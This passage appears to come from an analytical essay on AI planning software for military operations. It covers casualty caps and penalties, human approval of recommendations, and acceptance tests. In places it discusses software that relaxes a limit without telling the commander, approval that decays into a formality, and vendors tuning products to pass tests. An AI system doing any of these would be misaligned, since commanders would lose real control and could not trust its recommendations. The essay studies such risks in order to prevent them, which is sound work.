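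Schuller's examples concern enemy soldiers and civilians, but the same distinction applies to a side's own troops. Software can follow a goal such as "lose no more than five soldiers" if its estimates are sound. The Army's rule against unnecessary risk looks more like the ban on unnecessary suffering, but software can apply part of it by discarding every plan that is off the efficient frontier. It can't determine whether the river crossing is worth three deaths unless somebody supplies an exchange rate or a limit. Schuller's reasoning therefore supports letting software discard the wasteful plans while a commander chooses among the rest.

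The first premise looks weaker now than in 2019, because language models such as the ones behind COA-GPT accept instructions in ordinary words. But if a model is told only to balance risk against advantage, nobody has stated or checked how much risk it will accept for a given advantage. The commander may then know less about how the model weighs his soldiers' safety than if a programmer had entered a bad number for that trade-off, because the commander could have found and corrected the number.

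### When waiting for approval costs lives

The most serious objection to human approval is that soldiers can die while they wait for it. In the Patriot example, each missile that gets through kills ten soldiers, and each aircraft carries two people. Suppose a person checks every launch and catches 70 percent of the friendly aircraft that the system mislabels, about the share of the AI's errors that the West Point cadets would have caught. The check also takes time, so the battery misses some missiles it would otherwise have stopped.

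With a detector that mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000, the battery would shoot down an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft for each real missile, killing 0.8 airmen. A check that catches 70 percent of those errors would save 0.56 airmen per missile. The check would therefore cause more deaths than it prevents if it let through more than 5.6 percent of missiles.

| Friendly aircraft mislabelled | Airmen the check saves, per missile | Share of missiles it can let through before it costs lives overall |
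|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.6 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.56% |

A human check justifies some delay when the machine is inaccurate, but almost none when the machine is much more accurate. The right policy for a missile battery can therefore change as its software improves, provided somebody measures how often the software mislabels friendly aircraft.

This objection is much weaker against human approval of plans. Ten minutes comparing the two plans for the river crossing would add less than 3 percent to a six-hour attack and might save six soldiers. The delay could matter if software had to revise the plan every minute during the fighting, but a commander can set a limit on losses before the battle starts.

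According to Semafor, AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. If a weapon holds fire whenever it loses its signal, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, and the infantry relying on it lose their support. But if it may attack without a signal, nobody can stop it from attacking the wrong people.

A commander can reduce the problem by setting the area and time limit in advance. The weapon may then continue within them after losing contact. But this protects friendly troops only if they stay out of the area, and the jamming may also block any signal to the weapon that they have entered it.

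Keeping a person close enough to intervene can also put that person in danger. Schuller makes this point about submarines. A crew makes noise and can't survive as deep as a machine can, and a steering error can kill everyone aboard. An uncrewed submarine that has to communicate is also easier to hear than a silent one. Putting sailors aboard to correct the AI's mistakes could expose more of them to danger than the mistakes would. The risks are different on land, where friendly troops are often close to the targets and an uncorrected mistake is more likely to hit them.

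### Approval as a formality

Even when there is time for human approval, it may be only a formality. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. The experiments on automation bias give some support to this view. One sign that approval is a formality would be that a supervisor almost never refuses a recommendation, even though later checks find that many were wrong.

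The rules can also make refusal harder than approval. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon announcement about weapons that shoot down drones. Officials who decide whether units may use these weapons must treat delay as an operational risk and document the reasons for any refusal. The policy covers permission to field and use a system, not each shot, and it doesn't authorize compromising servicemembers' safety. The urgency is reasonable, since a base without such weapons has less protection from drones.

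But the announcement mentions no duty to explain an approval. An official who has to justify only refusals will find it easier to approve a weapon, even one that might hit friendly aircraft. Planning staffs would face the same pressure if they had to explain why they rejected the software's top-ranked plan but not why they followed it.

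## Design constraints that keep casualties in view

To reject the software's top-ranked plan because it would kill too many soldiers, a staff officer needs an estimate of how many would die. Any penalty or limit on deaths in the software depends on the same estimate, so designers first have to decide what the software counts.

### Counting people

The software's data should show how many people are in each vehicle, aircraft and position, so that an empty supply robot doesn't count the same as a full troop carrier. The count has to be updated as people get in and out. A Ukrainian ground robot may drive to the front empty and return with a wounded soldier. If he were killed on the way back, software that permanently listed the robot as uncrewed would record only the loss of a machine.

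*Course of Action (COA) Generation for Robotic Military Ground Vehicles* (Jane, Ferrying and colleagues, 2025) describes planning methods that produce thousands of options for robotic vehicles. The stated goals are energy, time and detection. Leaving out casualties makes sense only if the robot carries no one and its route doesn't draw fire onto nearby troops.

Commanders also need to see how uncertain the estimate is. A useful display would give the average number of deaths, the range that covers nine in ten simulated battles, and a separate figure for the seriously wounded. DeWees and colleagues want developers to show probabilities visually, because troops will go back to simpler tools if the new ones are hard to read. But the range covers only the uncertainties included in the simulation. If the far bank is undefended in every simulated battle, the range will be misleadingly narrow.

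### Penalties and caps

Once the software has an estimate of deaths, it can subtract points for each one, which is a penalty, or refuse any plan above a limit, which is a cap. With a cap, the software solves this problem:

maximize the chance of success, subject to expected deaths ≤ *d*.

The commander chooses the cap, *d*. Plans A, B, C and D for the hill had 12, 4, 1 and 3 expected deaths, so which one the software recommends depends on the cap.

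| Cap on expected deaths (*d*) | Plan selected | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | A | 90% |
| 4 to just under 12 | B | 80% |
| 3 to just under 4 | D | 65% |
| 1 to just under 3 | C | 60% |
| Under 1 | None | – |

A cap of 3.5 deaths selects D. No penalty can select D, because it lies below the straight line from C to B on a graph of success against deaths. At three deaths, that line is at 73.3 percent, so D would need a higher chance of success than that before any penalty favored it.

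*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this blind spot as well known. Weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine several goals in problems of this type, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). A designer who uses them therefore gives up some plans on the efficient frontier, probably without telling the commander. Constraints can recover those plans. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) shows that software can find an efficient solution inside a chosen target region by treating the region's edges as constraints.

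With only a cap, the software gets no credit for saving lives below the limit. If a plan E had a 64 percent chance of success and 1.5 expected deaths, the software would still pick D under a cap of 3.5, doubling the expected deaths to gain one percentage point. Adding a small penalty of one point per expected death fixes this. E then scores 62.5 and D scores 62, so the software picks E, while the cap still rules out A and B.

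A strict cap can also mislead. Plan B exceeds the limit of 3.5 deaths by half a death, but its chance of success is 15 percentage points higher than D's, and the casualty estimate is unlikely to be accurate to half a death. The software should therefore show the commander plans that narrowly exceed the cap.

### Teaching a cap to a learning system

A system that learns by trial and error usually needs a single score, so designers often turn the cap back into a penalty and let the penalty change during training. After each round, the rule is:

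new *k* = old *k* + *s* × (expected deaths − *d*), but never below zero.

Here *k* is the penalty per death and *s* is a small number that sets how fast *k* changes. The penalty rises while deaths are above the cap and falls while they are below it, so designers don't have to guess the right value in advance.

On the hill, with *d* at 3.5, *s* at 0.1 and *k* starting at zero, the system picks A twice, which raises the penalty to 1.7. It then picks B for 100 rounds, while the penalty rises to 6.7, and switches to C. The penalty falls, and the system goes back to B. From then on it repeats five rounds of B and one of C until training ends. Deaths average exactly 3.5, which meets the cap, but the system never picks D and breaks the cap in five rounds out of six. If the developers stopped training in one of those five rounds and installed the result, the army would get software that recommends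 plan B.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope that a fixed penalty will solve a problem with a cap. It also warns that methods like the rule above can fail to find the best policy when that policy has to choose actions at random. Its own methods are meant to make the final version of the system reliable, as well as the average over training.

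For a single attack, the commander should have the designers apply the cap on expected deaths to every plan separately, even though choosing between plans at random gives a better average result. Picking B five times in six and C otherwise gives a 76.7 percent chance of success with 3.5 expected deaths, far better than D. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for the problems it covers, that mixing a few efficient policies is enough to reach the best score. For hundreds of supply runs, an average cap with some mixing may be sensible. But a battalion attacks the hill once, and if the draw comes up B, its soldiers face four expected deaths, above the commander's cap of 3.5.

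### Limits on rare disasters

Like a penalty, a cap on expected deaths treats a plan that is certain to lose four soldiers the same as one with a 5 percent chance of losing 80 and otherwise no deaths. To distinguish them, the software can apply a second limit to the average number of deaths in the worst 5 percent of each plan's outcomes, a measure statisticians call conditional value at risk. This average is 4 for the first plan and 80 for the second, so a limit of 20 allows only the first.

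Designers should avoid a similar-sounding rule that deaths must stay below 20 in at least 95 percent of outcomes. A gamble that kills nobody 95 percent of the time would pass, no matter how many people it kills the other 5 percent of the time.

Averaging the worst 5 percent of outcomes has a weakness too. The plan whose route crosses a dam, with a 1 percent chance of 400 deaths, also scores 80, because the average spreads the 400 deaths over the whole 5 percent. A commander who thinks losing a battalion is worse than losing a company would need a further limit on the worst 1 percent.

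Rare outcomes are also hard to estimate. Goecks and Waytowich ran each COA-GPT plan ten times. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening in each run, ten runs would miss it about 60 percent of the time. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. More runs won't show the enemy blowing up the dam if the simulated enemy isn't programmed to do it.

### Showing the commander several plans

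With both penalties and caps, the commander has to choose a number before he has seen what he will give up for it. Hitch and McKean wanted analysts to show the frontier instead, and US Army researchers have since compared the two approaches in software. *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors* (Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty, 2023) describes the Mission Command Agents, programs that plan moves for simulated units in training exercises. The first version combined nine goals into one score, using hand-chosen weights. The new version searches for plans on the frontier.

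In one test, a unit had to cross a map divided into squares by a route that was short, offered good cover, and stayed close to the approach its orders specified. The shortest route took 15 moves, and more than 1,000 routes were equally short. When the program weighted the three goals equally, its top 30 routes were all minor variations on the shortest one. The first meaningfully different route, at 17 moves, ranked 987th, so an officer who read only the top 30 would not have known it existed. When the program searched the frontier instead, it produced 30 routes, all of which the researchers judged useful.

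Although the goals had equal weights, the total score closely followed distance, which overrode the other two goals. In a second test, with four units to position, higher totals tended to go with more firepower on the enemy and less cover. This suggests that including protection in a score may not be enough to protect troops, though the evidence is a correlation from one small problem.

The weighted score did well in a simpler test with a single unit, where its solutions lay directly on the frontier and covered most of it when the researchers tried a range of weights. The frontier search gave up a little quality for variety, which Kewley and colleagues accept because trainees shouldn't be able to predict a simulated enemy. In real operations, if deaths were one of the goals, a plan slightly off the frontier could lead to soldiers dying without any gain toward the other goals. An army that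 adapted the program would have to remove such plans before showing the rest.

The study had no casualty goal, and no commanders used the results to make decisions. It supports showing several plans, but it doesn't establish that officers would pick safer ones. Kewley and colleagues point out that fixed weights are hard to get right because an expert's preferred weights may change once he sees the plans they produce.

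Few officers can compare 30 plans under pressure, so somebody also has to decide which part of the frontier to show. If the software shows only A and B, the commander will think the safest way to take the hill would lead to four deaths. Always including the plan with the fewest deaths among those with a realistic chance of success would prevent this.

### Firing near friendly troops

Artillery units already use something close to a cap. US Army tables give risk-estimate distances for mortars and cannon, including the distance at which a soldier has a 0.1 percent chance of incapacitation. A soldier counts as incapacitated if he is physically unable to take part in an assault within five minutes of the attack. The figure assumes he is lying down in winter clothing and a helmet. Commanders use these distances only in combat and use separate minimum safe distances for training.

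Software could apply this standard by proposing closer strikes only if the commander on the ground approves them. But a limit on each strike doesn't limit the total risk. If 30 soldiers lie at exactly the 0.1 percent distance, and their risks are independent, one strike has a 3 percent chance of incapacitating at least one of them. After 20 such strikes, the chance is 45 percent. A human gunner might vary the distance, but a program that maximizes damage will go right up to the limit whenever that scores higher, so it also needs a cap on accumulated risk. The standard also counts only soldiers who can no longer fight, so it leaves out a soldier with a painful wound who could still join an assault.

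The US military's manual on close air support, *JP 3-09.3*, sets out boundaries that software could treat as constraints. No one may fire into a no-fire area unless the headquarters that set it up approves a particular mission, or a commander under attack from inside the area is responding with the minimum force needed to defend his troops. Where two friendly forces are moving towards each other, neither may fire across a restrictive fire line without coordinating with the other.

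These boundaries have to hold before the weapon leaves the aircraft. Some satellite-guided bombs fly to coordinates the crew entered, and nobody can redirect them after release. If the guidance or a control fin fails, they can land far from the target, so the manual advises flying them parallel to the front line of friendly troops when possible. A program that checked only the intended point of impact would miss this danger.

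The software would also need the troops' positions. An appendix to an older US Army manual, *Fratricide Prevention*, bases its approach on leaders knowing where their soldiers are and where they want them to fire. Tracking devices report positions with a delay, and jamming can stop the reports. During a two-minute delay, a soldier walking at 5 kilometers an hour can cover about 170 meters. During 20 minutes of jamming, a vehicle at 30 kilometers an hour can cover 10 kilometers. The software should therefore widen the safety distance as each report ages. After 20 minutes of jamming, that distance could rule out all artillery fire, and the infantry would lose its support when it may need it most. The same appendix tells leaders to avoid "at all costs" any reluctance to use their weapons at the critical time. A commander in contact with the enemy must therefore be able to override the wider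 distance, ideally after calling the unit whose reports have stopped through another channel.

### When losses exceed the forecast

Each unit in COA-GPT followed a single order until the battle ended, however badly it was going. A halt trigger would have prompted a review of those orders. With such a trigger, the software forecasts how many soldiers a plan will lose in each phase, compares the forecast with reports from the field, and alerts the commander when the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

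Early losses are the most informative. If a four-hour attack is expected to cause one death an hour, and deaths occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of eight or more over the whole attack is about 5 percent, and the chance of four or more in the first hour is about 2 percent. Four deaths in the first hour are therefore stronger evidence of a bad forecast than eight by the end, and they come while there is still time to change the plan. Real deaths often cluster, because one shell can kill several people, so a trigger based on these figures would give more false alarms than calculated.

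Stopping automatically would be dangerous. If eight soldiers have died and the rest of the company is halfway across the river, going on may kill two more and withdrawing under fire may kill five. A cap of eight total deaths would rule out both options, and a rule that stopped the attack at the cap would force the withdrawal, which may kill three more soldiers than going on. The trigger should instead give the commander a new comparison of the options from the troops' current position. The eight deaths matter to that comparison only as evidence that the forecast was wrong. An officer may be tempted to continue so that the eight did not die in vain, and DeWees and colleagues list attention to sunk costs among the biases that officers should learn to recognize.

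Reports from a battle are late and incomplete, especially when things are going badly. A platoon that has lost its radio may have lost many of its soldiers too. The software should alert the commander when a unit goes silent, and never treat the silence as zero losses.

### A named officer and a record

Each limit on deaths needs an officer who sets it and is accountable for it. The U.S. Army already has a standard form, the Deliberate Risk Assessment Worksheet, and planning software could attach a similar record to every plan. The record would include the officer's name, the limits, the plans the officer saw, the estimates for each, the reasons for choosing one, and any later changes. A family suing over a soldier's death would need much the same information.

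DeWees and colleagues expect commanders to have to write down their decisions about risking troops' lives so that machines can use them. In their example, the commander acknowledges a 12 percent chance that a servicemember won't survive and judges the target worth the risk. They think this would also help subordinates, because a lieutenant or machine that has lost contact with headquarters can act on the trade-off the commander recorded.

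Officers may choose different casualty limits when those limits are written down. An officer who fears an inquiry could set the limit so high that no plan ever breaks it, or so low that nobody can accuse him of wasting lives. A higher commander could spot both problems by comparing limits across similar operations. Officers would also need practice, and DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers show them hypothetical but realistic choices, so the officers can test whether their stated values lead to decisions they would defend.

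A cap on each plan also doesn't limit the total number of deaths. Ten attacks with three expected deaths each would all pass a cap of 3.5, but together they would kill about 30 people. If a superior thinks a whole operation is worth no more than 15 deaths, the software must add up the expected deaths from the separate plans and warn him when the total approaches 15. Otherwise a staff could get almost any operation under the cap by splitting it into small enough parts.

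### Acceptance tests

Before an army accepts planning software, it can test whether the program protects troops. The Air Force experiments counted how many plans were viable, and the missing measure is how many soldiers those plans would lose. Testers could measure this with a few kinds of problem:

- Give the program a plan that is clearly off the efficient frontier, and check that it never recommends it.
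- Keep the battle the same but put ten people aboard a vehicle that was empty, and check whether the ranking reflects the change.
- Raise the estimated deaths in the top-ranked plan step by step, and note when another plan overtakes it.

The last test reveals the program's exchange rate even if nobody wrote one down. If the plan stays ranked first no matter how many deaths it involves, the program gives deaths no weight. The test is most useful for language models, whose instructions may contain no rate. If the switching point changes when testers reword the same problem, the model has no stable rate and a commander can't rely on it.

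Passing the test would still leave some doubt. A program that makes wasteful recommendations on 1 percent of problems would get through 300 problems without making one about one time in 20. Suppliers may also tune their products to the test, so testers should keep some problems secret and write new ones after each software update. DeWees and colleagues want developers to show that their lists of options and estimates aren't biased towards "wanton destruction". An army could also ask them to show that these aren't biased towards casualties among its own troops.

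### Copying a trusted decision-maker

Designers can try to make the software decide as an officer would, instead of asking him for a number. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment to measure how closely algorithms match the decisions of trusted people when experts disagree about the right answer. It began with battlefield triage, deciding which of the wounded to treat first. DARPA (2023) named the companies Kitware and Parallax to build the software and CACI to evaluate it.

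Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested an early method on 62 written triage scenarios. Each scenario offered choices that reflected a high or low level of some attribute, such as fairness or sticking to protocol. The researchers described the desired level to a language model and asked it to choose. In the stronger version, they asked five times for the desired level and five times for its opposite, then counted each answer in the second set as a vote against the choice it picked.

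The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched the target in 83 percent of cases for high levels and 86 percent for low ones. Without instructions it scored about 50 percent, but that baseline means little because any answer that matches the high target misses the low one, so the two figures always add up to 100. Another model, Falcon, hardly improved with instructions.

Across models, utilitarianism and risk aversion, the two attributes that matter most for casualty planning, were harder to match than attributes such as protocol focus. Utilitarianism here means trying to save the most people. Risk aversion means accepting a somewhat worse average to avoid a wide spread of outcomes, which is also the purpose of a limit on rare disasters. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. Kitware (2025) reports that a later system scored 31 percent better on average than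 an unaligned baseline. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes that system's design. The language model only rates each option on each attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target. An inspector can check the ratings and the arithmetic separately.

The programme also tested whether people would hand decisions to such software. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. The researchers measured how each participant made triage decisions, then showed them decisions by AI systems that matched them closely or poorly. When participants had to choose between a matched system and a baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives the same figure as the target for the programme's second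 phase, raised from 60 percent.

The link between matching and trust was real but weak. The correlation was about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust. Participants also had to choose one of two machines and couldn't keep the decision themselves. The evaluation team works for CACI, but two of the researchers on the presentation are from Kitware, which built some of the software, so the test wasn't fully independent. In Britain, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the government laboratory Dstl, describes trials in October 2025 in which medics judged decisions without knowing that an AI had made them. Dstl had published no results by March 2026.

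None of this measures whether more of the wounded survive. A system can match its user's preferences perfectly and still treat the wrong person. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a case involving a thief and someone who tried to stop him. The baseline system treated the thief first because he was more seriously hurt. The system told to value moral desert treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit". Another attribute in the program measures how far a medic favors patients from his own unit. Researchers can measure these preferences without endorsing them, but software that acted on either preference could break the First Geneva Convention's rule on who is treated first.

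Applied to battle plans, this method could learn from hundreds of practice decisions how a respected commander trades lives against objectives. Making those decisions may be easier for him than naming a rate. But he would then have to supervise software that imitates his own judgment. If he tends to overlook the risk from enemy artillery, the software may learn to overlook it too, so its plans will look sensible to him. An officer whose decisions did not train the system would be a better check.

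### How the limits fail

Every limit on deaths depends on a forecast, and choosing plans with low forecasts favors those whose deaths are underestimated. Suppose every available plan would kill five soldiers, but the software forecasts three deaths for a third of the plans, five for another third and seven for the rest. The forecasts are right on average, but a cap of 3.5 forecast deaths would allow only the plans with a forecast of three, which would each kill five.

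Staffs can correct for this by comparing past forecasts with what happened. If units carrying out approved plans lost five soldiers for every three forecast, the software should multiply new forecasts by 5/3 before applying the cap. The correction requires data from many operations and honest reports, and it goes out of date when the enemy changes tactics.

Another defence is to run each plan through several casualty models and use the worst result, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls worst-case scoring. With three models whose errors are independent, only one in 27 bad plans would pass, instead of one in three. But the software would also reject more good plans. If a plan would lead to three deaths and each model is equally likely to forecast one, three or five, the plan passes a single model two times in three but passes all three models only 30 percent of the time. Hitch's complaint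 that worst-case rules are too cautious applies here, so a commander should be able to see which model rejected a plan and why.

An enemy can exploit limits meant to protect troops. If he learns that artillery software won't fire within a certain distance of friendly troops, he can move his own soldiers inside that distance. If he learns that an attack pauses after four deaths in the first hour, he can use his best weapons at the start. Keeping the limits secret and changing them between operations helps, though an enemy who watches enough battles may still work them out. The exceptions in the close air support manual are a better model than an absolute ban, because they let the commander under attack decide.

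A limit that counts only a side's own soldiers can also shift danger to other people. In the river crossing, the software could meet a cap of three deaths by sending an allied battalion over the most dangerous bridge first. The plan's total would be two deaths, leaving out nine more in the allied battalion. Similarly, shelling a crowded district instead of searching it shifts danger to civilians. The remedy is to forecast deaths separately for each group, show all the figures together and set a limit for each. With enough limits, however, no plan may satisfy them all. The software should then show the commander which limits conflict and leave the choice to him, because a program that relaxed a limit without telling him would be deciding the trade-off itself.

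Commanders will sometimes loosen a cap, sometimes with good reason. Raising the limit on the hill from 3.5 deaths to 4 admits plan B and lifts the chance of success from 65 to 80 percent. If failure would leave another battalion surrounded, the extra expected death may well be justified. The software can show this gain, but it should also show the effect of a tighter cap, because showing only the gains from a looser one would push officers toward accepting more deaths. Lowering the limit to one death, for example, saves two lives compared with plan D and reduces the chance of success by only five percentage points.

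The harder problem is officers raising the limit routinely. Requiring approval from the next level up, as the US Army's rules on risk already do, slows this down, but a busy superior may sign whatever arrives. The superior can, however, check the record of changes. If a headquarters raised its limit in 40 of its last 50 operations, either the limit was too low for the missions or the staff had stopped treating it as a limit, and the superior would have to ask them which.
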